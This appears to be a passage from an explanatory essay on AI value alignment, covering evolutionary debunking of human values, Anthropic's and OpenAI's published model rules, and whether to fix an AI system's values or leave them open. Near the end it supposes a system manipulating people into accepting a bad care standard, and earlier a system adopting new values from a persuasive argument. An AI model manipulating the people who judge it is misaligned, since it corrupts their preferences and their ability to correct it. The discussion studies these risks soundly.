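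A better method would take into account why people changed their minds. Opponents of slavery, for example, exposed false claims about enslaved people and made the suffering of enslaved people harder to ignore. A system could learn to give more weight to changes that followed from better information or from hearing people whom others had excluded. The system would then avoid treating every trend as progress, but its designers would need a standard for which reasons are good.

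In the new town, the history of slavery might be a reason to consult old people whom planners usually overlook, but it would not show whether those people should prefer a devoted child to an excellent machine.

### Did evolution give us unreliable values?

All these proposals rely on human values at some point. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, consider arguments that those values are unreliable because of their evolutionary origins.

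Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. An *evolutionary debunking argument* treats values in a similar way:

1. Natural selection strongly shaped some or all of our values.
2. Natural selection does not track moral truth.
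3. We therefore lack justification for those values.

Some versions of the argument apply only to certain values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, for instance, use it against self-interested values but not against impartial concern for everyone. A planner might use it against admiration for devoted children, because natural selection could favour people who help their relatives whether or not devotion is good in itself. But natural selection also shaped our enjoyment of rest and our dislike of hard work, so the argument could also weaken the case for machine care.

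In the most ambitious version of the argument, all our values are mistaken beyond repair. Developers would then have no known set of values to give an AI system. Telling it to follow the true moral theory would not solve the problem, because choosing that instruction is itself a value judgement.

Dale and Saad stress that these arguments are extremely controversial. Some critics think the same reasoning would undermine too many other beliefs. It may also be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up most of our beliefs because of it. If moral facts depend on our attitudes, as facts about etiquette do, evolution could have shaped both together without making the attitudes unreliable. But even an unsound argument could matter for safety, because a capable AI system might find it persuasive and change its values. Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach to alignment, in which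 several moral views share influence over decisions.

### What developers tell their models

Published rules for AI models already combine some of these answers. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to consider users' long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate requests, without being paternalistic. Anthropic also discourages flattery and the kinds of reliance on Claude that users would not endorse on reflection. Asking what users would endorse on reflection is a modest form of idealised judgement.

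Anthropic relies mainly on Claude's judgement in situations it has not foreseen, with a small number of absolute prohibitions. It also asks Claude to strongly prefer conventional behaviour, and to treat a conclusion that seriously conflicts with widely shared values as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. This should guard against clever arguments for terrible actions, but it helps less when the conventions no longer fit people's lives.

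In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI ranks instructions by authority and asks models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. It says that the assistant exists to help users, not to flatter them, and tells models not to adopt goals beyond those their instructions support. Intent can guide a model in many cases that an instruction did not mention, but it may give no guidance when the instruction's writer never imagined the new conditions.

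Both companies control revisions to their own documents, so neither has adopted the broad negotiation that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose. Publishing the rules lets outsiders criticise them but does not show that the models follow them.

### Fixing values early or leaving them open

Fixing a system's values early protects them from later manipulation but also prevents people from correcting the developers' mistakes. Yudkowsky points out that racial segregation on American buses is within living memory, and asks which of today's ordinary practices will horrify people in the future. A system that had permanently adopted the values of the segregation era might have resisted desegregation.

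Leaving values open allows correction but gives the system an opportunity to influence its judges. Suppose there is a 30% chance that today's standard for old people's care is seriously wrong for the new society. If developers fix it, they have a 70% chance of a good standard. If they leave it open and people correct a bad standard nine times out of ten, the chance rises to

0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97

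If there is also a probability m that the system manipulates people into accepting a bad standard, whatever they started with, the chance of a good result becomes 0.97 × (1 − m). Leaving the standard open is then better only if m is below about 28%. These numbers are invented, and we could not estimate the real m from satisfaction ratings alone, because people may be satisfied with what a system has manipulated them into wanting.

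Developers could make some protections permanent and leave other values open. For example, they might forbid a system from raising its score by changing what people want, but let residents vote on the form of care. Education and good advice also change what people want, however, so a complete ban would rule out much of the help an AI system could give. A narrower ban would need a way to distinguish legitimate influence, such as that of Diana's trainer, from illegitimate influence, such as that of Bob's conspiracy theories.

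Carroll and colleagues expect that designers will have to choose between helping only when the benefit is unambiguous, which may often mean doing nothing, and making difficult judgements about acceptable influence, which may turn out to be wrong. The planners of the new town cannot wait until everyone agrees, because old people need care in the meantime and children will come to see whatever arrangement they grow up with as normal.
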